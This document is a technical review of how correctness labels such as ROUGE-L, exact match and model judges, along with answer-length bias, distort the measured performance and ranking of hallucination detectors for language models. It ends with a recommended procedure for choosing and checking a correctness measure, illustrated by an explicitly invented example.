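EigenScore looks best if most near-misses are wrong. For example, "in the liver" has a ROUGE-L score of 0.67 against "in the duodenum", so it counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but incorrect at 0.7. If such answers are common, the stricter labels are better and EigenScore was right to flag them as likely hallucinations.

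Another possibility is that a strict measure leaves mostly short, standard answers in the "correct" class. Repeated samples of a short answer are often identical, which gives the lowest possible EigenScore. The detector would then be separating uniform wording from varied wording. Two worked examples in *INSIDE* suggest that wording has a large effect. Asked when mass in Latin ended, LLaMA-7B answered 1969 in nine of ten samples, but its wording ranged from "1969" to a full sentence about the Roman Missal. The EigenScore was −1.59. Asked who said "I will not go quietly into the night", the model named five different people, and the EigenScore was −1.61. Near-agreement on a year therefore scored as slightly more uncertain than a choice among five people.

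The third explanation is that many near-misses are correct answers that the detector wrongly flags as hallucinations. "Electors" is a good answer, but it also scores 0.67 and so fails at the 0.7 threshold. Exact match rejects correct answers that have an extra word or two, and longer answers tend to have higher EigenScores and lower perplexity. That would explain why EigenScore does better under exact match on CoQA, where answer lengths vary, while perplexity does worse. If so, labelling errors are raising EigenScore's AUROC.

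Research on similar detectors supports the idea that an answer's form affects its score, but not that length in particular does. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) wrote template answers to arithmetic, history and counting questions and spoiled one property at a time. They computed several scores from the internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it processed the answers. One of these, the hidden score, averages the logarithms of eigenvalues like EigenScore, but over the tokens of a single answer.

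With questions pooled, the hidden score detected irrelevant answers with an AUROC of 0.94 and answers cut short with 0.83, but the largest numerical errors with only 0.57. Answers that repeated themselves with conflicting numbers scored lower than correct answers, giving an AUROC of 0.03. Those answers were longer than the correct ones, so the score doesn't simply rise with length. EigenScore may behave differently because it compares several samples.

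#### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful addition would be to have people judge whether the near-misses are correct. If most were wrong, the first explanation would gain support. If most were right, the next step would be to check whether, among right answers only, those the measure rejects have higher EigenScores than those it accepts. Repeating the sweep on answers of equal length would show how much of the increase comes from length. Chen and colleagues report only the AUROC values, which aren't enough to answer these questions.

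*A Tale of Two Error Categories* makes a similar check for other detectors, using human labels for 100 TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B. For each measure, it plots detector scores separately for wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers. When answers scoring above 0.1 on ROUGE-L counted as correct, the measure's errors roughly cancelled out for semantic entropy but lowered the apparent performance of verbalised confidence, where the model states how sure it is. ROUGE-L at this threshold was about as accurate as the two model judges in the comparison, but its errors seemed to hurt verbalised confidence more than theirs did. A measure's overall accuracy therefore doesn't show which detectors its errors favour.

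### Choosing the measure that flatters a detector

Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much a researcher could gain by choosing the measure after seeing the results. They compared 14 detectors on question-answering datasets, using models from the Llama-3, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5 families. Their reference ranking used each detector's AUROC averaged over several model judges. They then looked for the measure and settings that most improved each detector's rank. The table shows how often some of the detectors finished in the top three. In a random ranking, each detector would finish there 21% of the time.

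| Detector | Reference ranking | Most favourable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| EigenScore | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |

Under a favorable correctness measure, perplexity goes from a below-average detector to one that finishes in the top three almost half the time. Answer length does even better, although it ignores what the answer says. TokenSAR, which weights perplexity toward words that matter for the meaning, gains nothing from the choice of measure. It rarely reached the top three under any of them, so it isn't a safer choice.

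The experiment shows what selection can do at worst, and its range of measures is wider than the three compared here. Ielanskyi and colleagues mainly study versions of ROUGE, another word-overlap measure called BLEU, and model judges with different prompts. (The shares in the reference column are all sixteenths, but 0.444 and 0.667 are ninths, so the two columns may not cover exactly the same tests.)

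Published work offers a precedent for almost any choice of correctness measure, so selection can matter even when researchers don't cheat. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* surveys 67 papers from 2020 to 2026. Of these, 26 used a model judge, 19 word overlap, 14 exact or approximate string matching and 11 semantic similarity, with some using more than one. ROUGE thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 all appear. Only 14 of the 61 papers with automatic labels checked them against human judgments.

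Ielanskyi and colleagues found that ROUGE-1, which counts single shared words, gave exactly the same ranking of detectors as the adaptive versions of ROUGE (presumably ROUGE-L and its relatives), because the reference answers are short. On CoQA and SQuAD, the rankings differed mainly between word-overlap measures and model judges.

In a strange exception, the judges' rankings were closer to those of ROUGE-2 and BLEU than to those of the other ROUGE versions. The usual code returns zero for ROUGE-2 if either text has fewer than two words, and for BLEU if either has fewer than four. ROUGE-2 so labels every one-word answer a hallucination, even when it is identical to the reference. Similar rankings are therefore weak evidence that two measures label answers equally well.

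AlignScore, which agreed well with human judgments in the study by Santilli and colleagues, ranked the detectors differently from every other measure. Ielanskyi and colleagues used its smaller version with default settings and suspect that adjusting it would bring its ranking closer to theirs.

### How large a lead has to be

The exact-match results in *INSIDE* show roughly how often a detector that leads another under ROUGE-L still leads under exact match. Two models, four datasets and four detectors give 48 pairwise comparisons, which the next table groups by the size of the ROUGE-L lead.

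| Lead under ROUGE-L | Comparisons | Same order under all three measures | Reversed or tied under at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| 2 to under 5 points | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| 5 to under 10 points | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 10 points or more | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The only reversal of a lead above two points involves the suspected misprint for perplexity on SQuAD. If that figure is correct, leads of 7.1 points under embedding similarity and 8.5 under exact match become a deficit of 3.0 under ROUGE-L. The comparisons reuse the same few detectors and answers, so the table provides less evidence than 48 separate experiments would.

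A one-point lead is too small to show that one detector is better than another, and the same caution applies to small improvements within a method. Chen and colleagues found that limiting extreme values in the model's internal vectors raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.6 to 1.2 points, but they tested this only with embedding-similarity labels. Because the change also helped two other detectors in every test, the evidence that it helps is stronger than the evidence for the size of the gain.

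A detector that leads by five points under one of the three measures usually still leads under another, but SentenceSAR lost leads of 5.5 and 6.1 points when the measure changed. A lead of about five points is especially doubtful when one of the detectors works in much the same way as the measure. In *INSIDE*, every ten-point lead held under the other measures, though its size often changed.

Even a ten-point lead may not reflect the detectors' real order, since all three measures can mark right answers wrong for their wording. *The Illusion of Progress* found only a moderate correlation, 0.55, between AUROCs under ROUGE and under a model judge. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* tests this more directly, using human labels. On the TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B, verbalised confidence led semantic entropy by 16 points under human labels (AUROC 0.92 to 0.76). It trailed by 5 points on average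 (0.73 to 0.78) under the least accurate group of measures, which included exact match, and by 3 points (0.70 to 0.73) under the middle group, which included ROUGE-L above 0.3.

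## ROUGE-L labels, model-judge labels and the effect of answer length

All three automatic measures can reject a correct answer because of its wording, so comparing them with one another can't show how much of a detector's AUROC depends on that mistake. *The Illusion of Progress* compares ROUGE-L with a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, whose labels were much closer to human labels in the study of 200 Mistral answers.

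The researchers collected answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, two small open models far behind the best of 2026. They used 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD, without showing the models the SQuAD passages. Each model gave one main answer per question, which was labelled, and ten additional, more varied samples for the detectors that need them. Under ROUGE-L, an answer counted as correct if it scored above 0.3. The judge labelled each answer correct, incorrect or a refusal, and refusals counted as hallucinations. GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4.1 agreed as judges with kappas of 0.85 to 0.94 on these datasets, so the choice between them matters little.

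Two of the six detectors are new here. LogDet takes the model's internal vectors for a single answer and computes the log-determinant of their covariance matrix. eRank (effective rank) estimates how many independent directions such vectors spread over. The researchers adapted eRank for hallucination detection themselves.

Each cell in the next table gives AUROC first with ROUGE-L labels, then with the judge's labels. The prompt asked for a brief answer but contained no sample questions. In the last row, the detector is the length of the main answer, and longer answers count as more likely to be hallucinations.

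| Detector | Llama, NQ-Open | Llama, SQuAD | Llama, TriviaQA | Mistral, NQ-Open | Mistral, SQuAD | Mistral, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.709 / 0.700 | 0.703 / 0.687 | 0.733 / 0.789 | 0.852 / 0.584 | 0.516 / 0.500 | 0.843 / 0.627 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.521 / 0.605 | 0.558 / 0.611 | 0.563 / 0.636 | 0.718 / 0.645 | 0.734 / 0.657 | 0.586 / 0.596 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 / 0.742 | 0.707 / 0.705 | 0.769 / 0.832 | 0.836 / 0.729 | 0.784 / 0.701 | 0.726 / 0.707 |
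| EigenScore | 0.816 / 0.686 | 0.720 / 0.638 | 0.752 / 0.734 | 0.873 / 0.669 | 0.803 / 0.648 | 0.775 / 0.652 |
| eRank | 0.825 / 0.632 | 0.754 / 0.621 | 0.717 / 0.660 | 0.925 / 0.678 | 0.518 / 0.511 | 0.851 / 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.511 / 0.515 | 0.521 / 0.536 | 0.604 / 0.509 | 0.628 / 0.508 | 0.562 / 0.518 | 0.843 / 0.606 |
| Answer length | 0.834 / 0.616 | 0.777 / 0.622 | 0.760 / 0.691 | 0.934 / 0.634 | 0.860 / 0.624 | 0.929 / 0.673 |

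The table has 36 comparisons, excluding the length row. AUROC is lower with the judge's labels in 28 of them and higher in 8, and the median change is a fall of 6.5 points. The median fall is about 11 points for Mistral but about one for Llama. With Llama, the AUROC of length-normalised entropy rises on all three datasets, and perplexity and semantic entropy both gain about six points on TriviaQA. The paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods" fits Mistral much better than Llama.

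The change in ranking matters at least as much as the change in level. With ROUGE-L labels, eRank comes first among the six detectors in four of the six columns, and semantic entropy in only one. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy comes first in all six. The researchers report eRank as a negative result, although anyone who had developed it using ROUGE-L alone would have had good reason to announce it as the new best detector.

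### The 45.9% drop

The best-known figure from the paper is a drop of 45.9%, for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. AUROC goes from 0.852 to 0.584, a difference of 0.268. The researchers divided this difference by the lower figure. Dividing by the starting value, as one normally would for a drop, gives 31.5%. (Another table in the same paper does divide by the ROUGE-L figure, which is why eRank's average drop on Llama appears as 20.2% in one place and 16.7% in another.)

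Perplexity's PR-AUC of 0.664 in this case is a more serious problem than the percentage, because it is impossibly low, as noted in the discussion of summary statistics. One explanation is that higher perplexity went with *correct* answers on Mistral, and the code then reversed the direction of the score so that AUROC came out above 0.5.

The figures for TriviaQA support this explanation. ROUGE-L labelled 29.0% of Mistral's TriviaQA answers correct. At that rate, a score that identifies correct answers with an AUROC of 0.843 and is normally distributed within each class should have a PR-AUC of about 0.70 for correct answers, and the reported value is 0.690. For NQ-Open, the same calculation gives about 0.42, but the reported value is 0.664. The two would roughly agree if the code had also replaced a PR-AUC of 0.336 with 1 − 0.336.

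Correct answers can have higher perplexity than incorrect ones if they are shorter. Suppose a model gives the name in its answer a probability of 0.3. If the answer is only that name, as a single token, the average negative log probability per token is 1.20. If the name is in a sentence with 11 other tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, the average falls to 0.15. Mistral's long answers would look confident merely because most of their words are easy to predict.

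All this is inferred from the published numbers, not from the code. If it is right, perplexity's AUROC as a hallucination detector was about 0.15 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.42 with the judge's. (The judge-label PR-AUC, 0.536, is also below its chance level of 0.61.) Perplexity would then have tended to rank correct answers as more likely to be hallucinated than hallucinated ones under both sets of labels, and the "drop" in AUROC would be a rise towards chance.

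Length-normalised entropy may even have changed direction. On the same answers, its PR-AUC is below chance with ROUGE-L labels (0.882 against 0.922) and above chance with the judge's labels (0.664 against 0.610). Its AUROC may therefore have risen from 0.28 to 0.645, whereas the paper reports a fall from 0.718 to 0.645. Semantic entropy and EigenScore, which lose 10.7 and 20.4 points, are safer examples of ROUGE-L's effect on Mistral because their AUROC and PR-AUC are both above chance on NQ-Open under both sets of labels.

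### Sample questions in the prompt

The researchers repeated the experiment with five sample questions and short answers in the prompt (few-shot prompting). The table shows the average AUROC over the three datasets with ROUGE-L labels minus the average with the judge's labels, in points.

| Detector | Llama, no samples | Llama, five samples | Mistral, no samples | Mistral, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
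| Perplexity | −1.0 | −0.1 | 16.7 | 14.2 |
| Length-normalised entropy | −7.0 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 9.5 |
| Semantic entropy | −0.9 | −3.1 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| EigenScore | 7.7 | 1.5 | 16.1 | 6.6 |
| eRank | 12.7 | 2.9 | 15.4 | 13.3 |
| LogDet | 2.5 | 1.1 | 13.4 | 3.8 |

With Llama and five sample questions, the gap is about three points or less for every detector, although it grows from 0.9 to 3.1 for semantic entropy. With Mistral, it remains large for perplexity and eRank and doubles for length-normalised entropy. Sample answers reduce the problem, but researchers can't assume they remove it.

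The shares of answers labelled correct suggest why the two models differ. On NQ-Open with sample questions, ROUGE-L labelled 28.1% of Llama's answers correct and the judge labelled 29.2% correct. For Mistral, the figures were 20.9% and 35.8%, so ROUGE-L must still have rejected many answers that the judge accepted.

Part of Llama's improvement comes from more refusals rather than better formatting. The sample questions raised its refusals on NQ-Open from 139 to 692, and the share of answers that the judge accepted fell from 43.2% to 29.2%. The judge and ROUGE-L both label refusals as hallucinations, so more refusals increase their agreement. About 27% of the answers that the judge labeled as hallucinated were refusals, so the detectors' AUROC in this setting partly reflects how well they detect refusals.

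### Length as a detector

*The Illusion of Progress* tests three detectors that use only answer length: the length of the main answer, the average length of the ten sampled answers, and the standard deviation of their lengths. With ROUGE-L labels and no example questions in the prompt, the best of the three beats all six real detectors on every dataset with both models. The best is the length of the main answer, except for Llama on TriviaQA, where average length is slightly better.

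With ROUGE-L labels, answer length scores 0.934 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, which would look excellent for a new detector. Its score falls to 0.634 with the model judge's labels.

If we treat the judge's labels as correct, a perfect detector would score at most 0.83 against ROUGE-L's labels on these answers, as calculated earlier. On TriviaQA the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.75, so a perfect detector would rank below a simple word count, which scores 0.929.

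The real detectors also track length to varying degrees. The paper gives these Pearson correlations.

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.826 | 0.894 |
| eRank | 0.763 | 0.803 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.436 | 0.631 |
| Perplexity | 0.841 | −0.423 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.305 | −0.753 |
| LogDet | −0.185 | 0.311 |

EigenScore and eRank correlate strongly and positively with answer length on both models, and they are the only two detectors whose AUROC falls in all six columns of the first table. This is the shared bias that the algebra of labelling errors predicts, in which ROUGE-L marks long correct answers as wrong and the detectors flag long answers.

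Dividing by the number of tokens evidently doesn't make a score independent of length. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found the same with Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarisation and school mathematics. Perplexity and average token entropy both fell as the output got longer, although both formulas already correct for length. The unadjusted probability of the whole sequence showed the opposite trend, making longer outputs look less certain. It is unclear why perplexity rises so strongly with length for Llama in *The Illusion of Progress*, but the direction of the trend clearly depends on the model and the task as well as the formula.

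A high correlation with length doesn't prove that a detector measures only length. A better test is whether it beats length on labels that don't share the length bias. With the judge's labels and sample questions in the prompt, EigenScore leads average length by 1.4 to 4.6 points on Llama. On Mistral it is level on NQ-Open (0.686 against 0.683) and behind on the other two datasets. Semantic entropy does better, beating the best length baseline by 3.4 to 8.8 points in every column without sample questions. With sample questions, it falls behind only on Mistral's SQuAD answers (0.698 against 0.705) and ties on Llama's NQ-Open answers. Length can therefore match or exceed semantic entropy, as the paper states, but it usually doesn't.

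#### Repeating the same answer

In another experiment, the researchers copied the sentences of Mistral's answers one, two or four times. This made the answers longer without adding facts, yet AUROC rose on every dataset.

| Dataset | Original | One repetition | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

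The ROUGE-L formula explains how this can happen. "It was Paris" scores 0.5 against the reference "Paris" and passes a threshold of 0.3, but the same answer written twice scores 0.29 and fails. The single word "Paris" still passes when written five times, with a score of 0.33. At five copies, an answer that contains the reference can pass only if the original answer was no more than about 1.13 times as long as the reference. The "correct" class has then shrunk to the shortest answers, so any detector that tracks length can easily separate the classes.

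The paper doesn't name the detector behind these figures. The starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those published for perplexity, but the SQuAD value matches none of the published results. The paper also doesn't report the same test with judge labels, which would have been a useful control because a judge should give "Paris" and "Paris Paris" the same label. The experiment is good evidence that ROUGE-L labels raise the AUROC of detectors whose scores correlate with answer length, but it can't show how much of any published AUROC comes from that correlation.

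### The ranking under seven measures

Santilli and colleagues tested the same idea with more correctness measures. They scored eight detection methods on four datasets (TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD and SimpleQA), using answers from Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B. Their seven measures were ROUGE-L, ROUGE-1, the SQuAD F1 score, BERTScore, cosine similarity of sentence vectors, AlignScore and a prompted model judge. They also included two length baselines, which count tokens and characters.

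When results were averaged over models and datasets, the ranking of the methods changed with the measure. The length baselines were competitive under the word-overlap and embedding measures but came last under AlignScore and the prompted judge. The three measures that agreed best with people (the judge, AlignScore and ROUGE-L recall) also gave more stable rankings than the others.

Perplexity, whole-answer probability and probes (small classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors) moved the most. Whole-answer probability depends on length because it is the product of the token probabilities. At 0.9 per token, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer only 0.12. Santilli and colleagues suspect that this dependence inflated the method's ranking in an earlier benchmark. Probes differ because their training labels came from either the judge or ROUGE-L recall,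 and a probe can learn that measure's errors.

This study extends the finding to embedding similarity, which *The Illusion of Progress* did not use to score detectors. It also finds that length is much less useful when a model judge provides the labels. One likely reason is that Santilli and colleagues' prompt asked for a single brief but complete sentence, which leaves little room for length to vary, whereas Mistral's answers in *The Illusion of Progress* ranged from a single word to more than 100 tokens. The two results also don't necessarily conflict, because length can rank last without scoring 0.5.

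### Whether length is a real signal

One could reply that a detector should use length if wrong answers really are longer. The judge's labels provide some evidence that they are. When Mistral answered briefly with sample questions in the prompt, the median length was 16 for answers the judge accepted and 46 for those it rejected (the paper gives no unit). The AUROC of 0.634 for length is also well above chance.

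The judge might share some of ROUGE-L's bias, since Valjakka and colleagues found that even strong judges disagree with a human annotator more often on long answers. Evidence that doesn't depend on a judge is therefore more convincing.

Human labels can also depend on length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses RAGTruth, in which people marked every passage of a response that the source text didn't support. A response counts as hallucinated if even one passage is unsupported, so longer responses have more chances to fail. If each sentence carried a constant 10% risk of hallucination, 27% of three-sentence responses would contain one, compared with 65% of ten-sentence responses. Length could therefore predict such labels even if longer responses were no less reliable sentence by sentence. The researchers included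 response length as a baseline to check whether the uncertainty scores add any information beyond length.

Mathematics can be graded without penalising long outputs, because only the final answer counts. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) graded the answers of eight open models by comparing numbers or option letters. Output length still had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Length here includes the working before the answer, so a long output probably indicates a hard problem. The length of a short factual answer is a much weaker sign of difficulty.

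*U-Space* (2026) supports the same view with reasoning models. It reports that wrong reasoning traces were longer than right ones on all four of its benchmarks, with median ratios from 1.33 to 4.79, although the two groups overlapped a lot. When the researchers lengthened a trace without adding information, some uncertainty scores still changed, and two kinds of score moved in opposite directions. A detector can therefore react to both real difficulty and padding.

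The usefulness of length also depends on how freely answers can vary in length. *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of answers about chest X-rays, found that length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.782 overall and 0.898 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On short, targeted questions, the AUROC was 0.449, slightly worse than chance. In Althoubi's tests, length's AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 when the signal was moved from one mathematics benchmark to other datasets, the largest drop of any signal in most models.

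#### Longer answers by instruction

*The Illusion of Progress* also tests whether answer length itself causes errors. Mistral answered the same questions under each of four instructions, and the judge labelled the answers.

| Instruction | Share labelled correct | Average length, correct | Average length, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| As briefly as possible | 69.7% | 29.5 | 65.7 |
| In a few words | 69.8% | 28.7 | 60.3 |
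| No instruction on length | 63.4% | 104.2 | 140.7 |
| Detailed and comprehensive | 60.4% | 196.9 | 197.1 |

The main text concludes that length helps cause hallucination, while an appendix argues that it is "not a direct causal factor". The appendix seems closer to the truth. A longer answer gives the judge more claims to object to, so the share labelled correct could fall even if the model got the central fact right just as often. The middle half of the detailed answers also fall between about 181 and 213 in length, a narrow range which suggests that an output limit cut many of them off.

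In the last row, where the instruction made all answers long, right and wrong answers had the same average length, and length no longer predicted correctness. Length seems to help mainly when the instruction doesn't set it. A separate test suggests that difficulty causes both longer answers and more errors. Rewriting 1,000 TriviaQA questions to be vaguer lowered the share labelled correct from 66.4% to 56.4% and made both right and wrong answers longer.

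#### Separating the real part from the artefact

On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, using length to detect hallucinations scores 13 points above chance with the judge's labels and 43 points above chance with ROUGE-L's. If ROUGE-L's errors were unrelated to length, the second figure would be only about 9 points. So even if all 13 points under the judge reflect a real tendency for wrong answers to be longer, most of the 43 points under ROUGE-L come from its labelling errors.

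Controlling for answer length shows whether a detector measures anything else. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) selected hallucinated and correct answers from the same length ranges, for four models and two datasets. A length-only detector then scored between 0.500 and 0.530, so length could not explain higher scores from other detectors. Althoubi instead subtracted the part of each score that length predicts. For one model on mathematics problems, counting words that suggest doubt, such as "maybe" and "wait", had an AUROC of 0.807 before the correction and 0.474 after it, because longer outputs contained more of these words.

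Such corrections can remove real information when output quality depends on length. Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit one straight line predicting the uncertainty score from length and another predicting output quality from length. They subtract the first trend from the score and, for tasks where quality depends on length, add the second back. In their data, translation quality hardly changed with length, accuracy on school mathematics fell as answers got longer, and the scores of summaries rose slightly. However, fitting the second line requires quality labels. If those come from ROUGE-L, its penalty on long answers will appear as a real fall in quality, and the correction will put the length bias back into the detector.

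## How to choose, check and report a measure

Much of the trouble in these comparisons began before anyone computed an AUROC, with a prompt that invited long answers or a threshold copied from another paper. A researcher can avoid most of it by working in this order:

1. Fix the prompt, the answer format and the treatment of refusals.
2. Choose a correctness measure that suits the answers.
3. Have people grade a random sample of the answers.
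4. Set any threshold on one part of that sample.
5. On the other part, estimate the precision of acceptances and of rejections, and test whether the errors vary with answer length and detector score.
6. Run a baseline that uses only answer length.
7. Report at least two measures, with bootstrap intervals.

The threshold comes before the two precisions because both of them change with it.

### Prompt, answer format and refusals

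*Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) made exact match workable by controlling the format of the answers before scoring them. It prompted LLaMA-13B with 32 sample questions and their answers, then cut each TriviaQA answer at the first line break, comma or full stop. Prompting with sample questions is worth copying, but cutting at commas and full stops is risky because it turns "J. R. R. Tolkien" into "J" and "September 8, 2010" into "September 8". Cutting only at the line break would keep both answers intact.

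The prompt should explicitly ask chat models for the answer alone, and the length limit should let them finish. Reading 20 or 30 answers is enough to spot full sentences and answers that break off. After this check, the prompt should stay fixed, because a researcher who changes it after seeing detector scores is also choosing the labels.

Papers treat refusals in at least three ways. The judge in *CHORD* (2026) labels them separately, but the benchmark then counts them as not hallucinated. Li and colleagues exclude them, and *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations. For a model with 600 right answers, 300 wrong ones and 100 refusals, these rules give hallucination rates of 30%, 33% and 40%. Excluding refusals and reporting their number is probably the clearest choice.

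The researcher also has to decide whether any answer that goes beyond the reference counts as a hallucination, or whether only false answers do. Valjakka and colleagues recommend that every benchmark paper state which definition it uses.

### A measure for each kind of answer

| Answers | Main labels | Second measure | What to look for in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word, name or number | Exact match with a full list of aliases; numbers compared as values | Model judge | Right answers under another name |
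| Phrase | Model judge told to accept true additions | ROUGE-L recall | Answers that leave out a word the question supplies |
| Sentence | Model judge with the same rule | AlignScore or ROUGE-L recall | False additions, negation, several candidates in one answer |
| Checkable (code, calculations, option letters) | A program that runs or computes the answer | Usually unnecessary | Weak tests, badly extracted answers |

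Embedding similarity isn't the first choice in any row. It did no better than word overlap in most of the comparisons with human labels, and each encoder needs its own threshold. It can still be useful as an extra measure, for example to compare new results with those in *INSIDE*.

For answers that are names or phrases, a benchmark can apply exact match first and send only the rejected answers to a judge, because exact match seldom accepts a wrong answer.

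### Grading the sample

A judge's published accuracy is a poor substitute for checking the judge on a sample of one's own answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares GPT-5-mini's verdicts with human labels for 1,853 TruthfulQA answers and finds 95.3% agreement, but GPT-5-mini rejected 8.5% of the right answers and accepted only 0.46% of the wrong ones. Nearly half of these answers were wrong, so about 91% of the judge's rejections were correct.

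If the same judge, with the same two error rates, graded a model that gets 88% of its answers right, only about 61% of the judge's rejections would be justified. GPT-5-mini itself scored about 88% on TriviaQA in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026).

The sample should be drawn at random from the answers that the detectors will score. If one label is rare, it is better to sample each label separately, for example 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers. This doesn't bias the precision of either label, because each precision is calculated only from answers with that label. Any figure for the whole dataset, such as the model's accuracy, then needs weights to restore the original proportions.

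One grader is often not enough. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that a single trained annotator was right about 77% of the time, while two annotators who agreed were right about 89% of the time. They therefore started with two people per sentence. If there was no clear majority, they added two more, and then another two if needed. Their annotators had to check answers against long source texts, so short factual answers should be easier to grade. For those, two graders are usually enough, with a third to settle disagreements.

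The graders shouldn't see the judge's verdict or the detector score. They also need to know whether they may look facts up, and a tick box can record when they do. Valjakka and colleagues allowed lookups but didn't record how often they happened, so they can't say how often the reference answer was insufficient.

Once the human labels exist, they can also replace the automatic ones in the final results. *Refusing the Impossible* does this for its 138 graded responses. It also reports a precision of 0.89 for hallucinations, which is the precision of the judge's rejections.

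### Threshold, errors and intervals

Choosing a threshold and testing it on the same answers makes a measure look better than it is. For BERTScore on Llama-3-8B's answers, Valjakka and colleagues got a kappa of 0.387 when they used the same answers for both steps and 0.318 when they used separate data. The chosen thresholds were all 0.85 or 0.86, so changing a BERTScore threshold by even 0.01 can matter. Each model also needs its own threshold.

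The test for length splits the answers that graders considered right into a shorter and a longer half, and compares how many the measure rejected in each. The test for detector score pairs each rejected answer with each accepted one from the same set, and counts how often the rejected answer has the higher score. A figure near 50% means that the mistaken rejections are unrelated to that detector. Both tests also work on wrong answers, if the measure accepted enough of them.

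A length-only baseline takes one line of code. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, use a similar but broader control, a text-similarity score computed without the model's internal states. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, where their test prompts contained both a right and a wrong answer. They flag any detector whose AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's. The same rule seems reasonable for a length-only baseline.

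For a bootstrap interval, the researcher draws questions at random with replacement until the new set is as large as the original, recomputes the AUROC, and repeats this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two detectors, the researcher computes the difference between their AUROCs in each round, using the same questions for both, because two separate intervals can overlap even when one detector is clearly better. These intervals don't account for errors in the labels, so the report needs a second measure.

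### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are made up. A team has 3,000 short answers from a chat model and wants to know whether detector A or detector B is better. It considers two measures, ROUGE-L and a model judge. It uses 100 graded answers to set the ROUGE-L threshold at 0.2. People then grade another 200 answers and find 140 right and 60 wrong.

| | ROUGE-L above 0.2 | Model judge |
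|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers, right and wrong | 110 and 12 | 134 and 4 |
| Rejected answers, right and wrong | 30 and 48 | 6 and 56 |
| Precision of acceptances | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Precision of rejections, with 95% interval | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.72) | 0.90 (0.80 to 0.95) |
| Right answers rejected, shorter half | 3 of 70 | 2 of 70 |
| Right answers rejected, longer half | 27 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| AUROC of detector A, all 3,000 answers | 0.79 | 0.68 |
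| AUROC of detector B, all 3,000 answers | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| AUROC of answer length, all 3,000 answers | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The two measures rank the detectors differently, so the team must check which measure's labels to trust. ROUGE-L marks nine times as many right answers as wrong in the longer half of the answers as in the shorter half. When a right answer that ROUGE-L marks as wrong is paired with one it marks as right, detector A gives the first a higher score in 80% of pairs. Detector B does so in 52%, which is within the noise of the 50% expected by chance. ROUGE-L's errors therefore favour detector A. They also favour using answer length alone as a detector, which beats detector B under ROUGE-L.

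The judge makes far fewer errors. Six wrong rejections are too few to show whether these errors correlate with answer length or either detector's score, so the team could grade more of the rejected answers. But if errors this rare are unrelated to the detectors' scores, they would lower B's AUROC only from about 0.80 to 0.76.

The human labels give AUROCs of 0.70 for A and 0.80 for B. With only 200 answers, the interval for B's lead runs from about −1 to 21 points, so the human labels alone aren't enough to tell whether B is better. With the judge's labels on all 3,000 answers, the lead is 8 points and the interval runs from 5 to 11.

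The team chooses the judge for its main results and concludes that B is better on these answers. It also publishes the ROUGE-L results, where the order is reversed, and the length test that explains the reversal. If most of the correct answers the judge rejected had also been long, the team would next have rewritten the judge's prompt and graded a fresh sample.

### Is the accuracy plausible?

The share of answers labelled correct can show that something is wrong before anyone grades a sample. Mittal and Mittal (2026) used such a check in *Does the Ranking Hold?*. They tested four detectors on two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. They compressed both models to 4-bit precision, as people do to run them on phones and laptops. Each model answered 200 questions from TruthfulQA and 200 from TriviaQA.

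Mittal and Mittal labelled TruthfulQA answers by word overlap with the dataset's multiple-choice options. This put accuracy at 62.0% for Llama and 59.5% for Qwen, but they point out that published TruthfulQA accuracy for models of this size is below 30%. All eight AUROCs fell between 0.46 and 0.59, while the same detectors scored 0.69 to 0.89 on TriviaQA. They conclude that the labelling rule, not the detectors, caused the poor TruthfulQA results.

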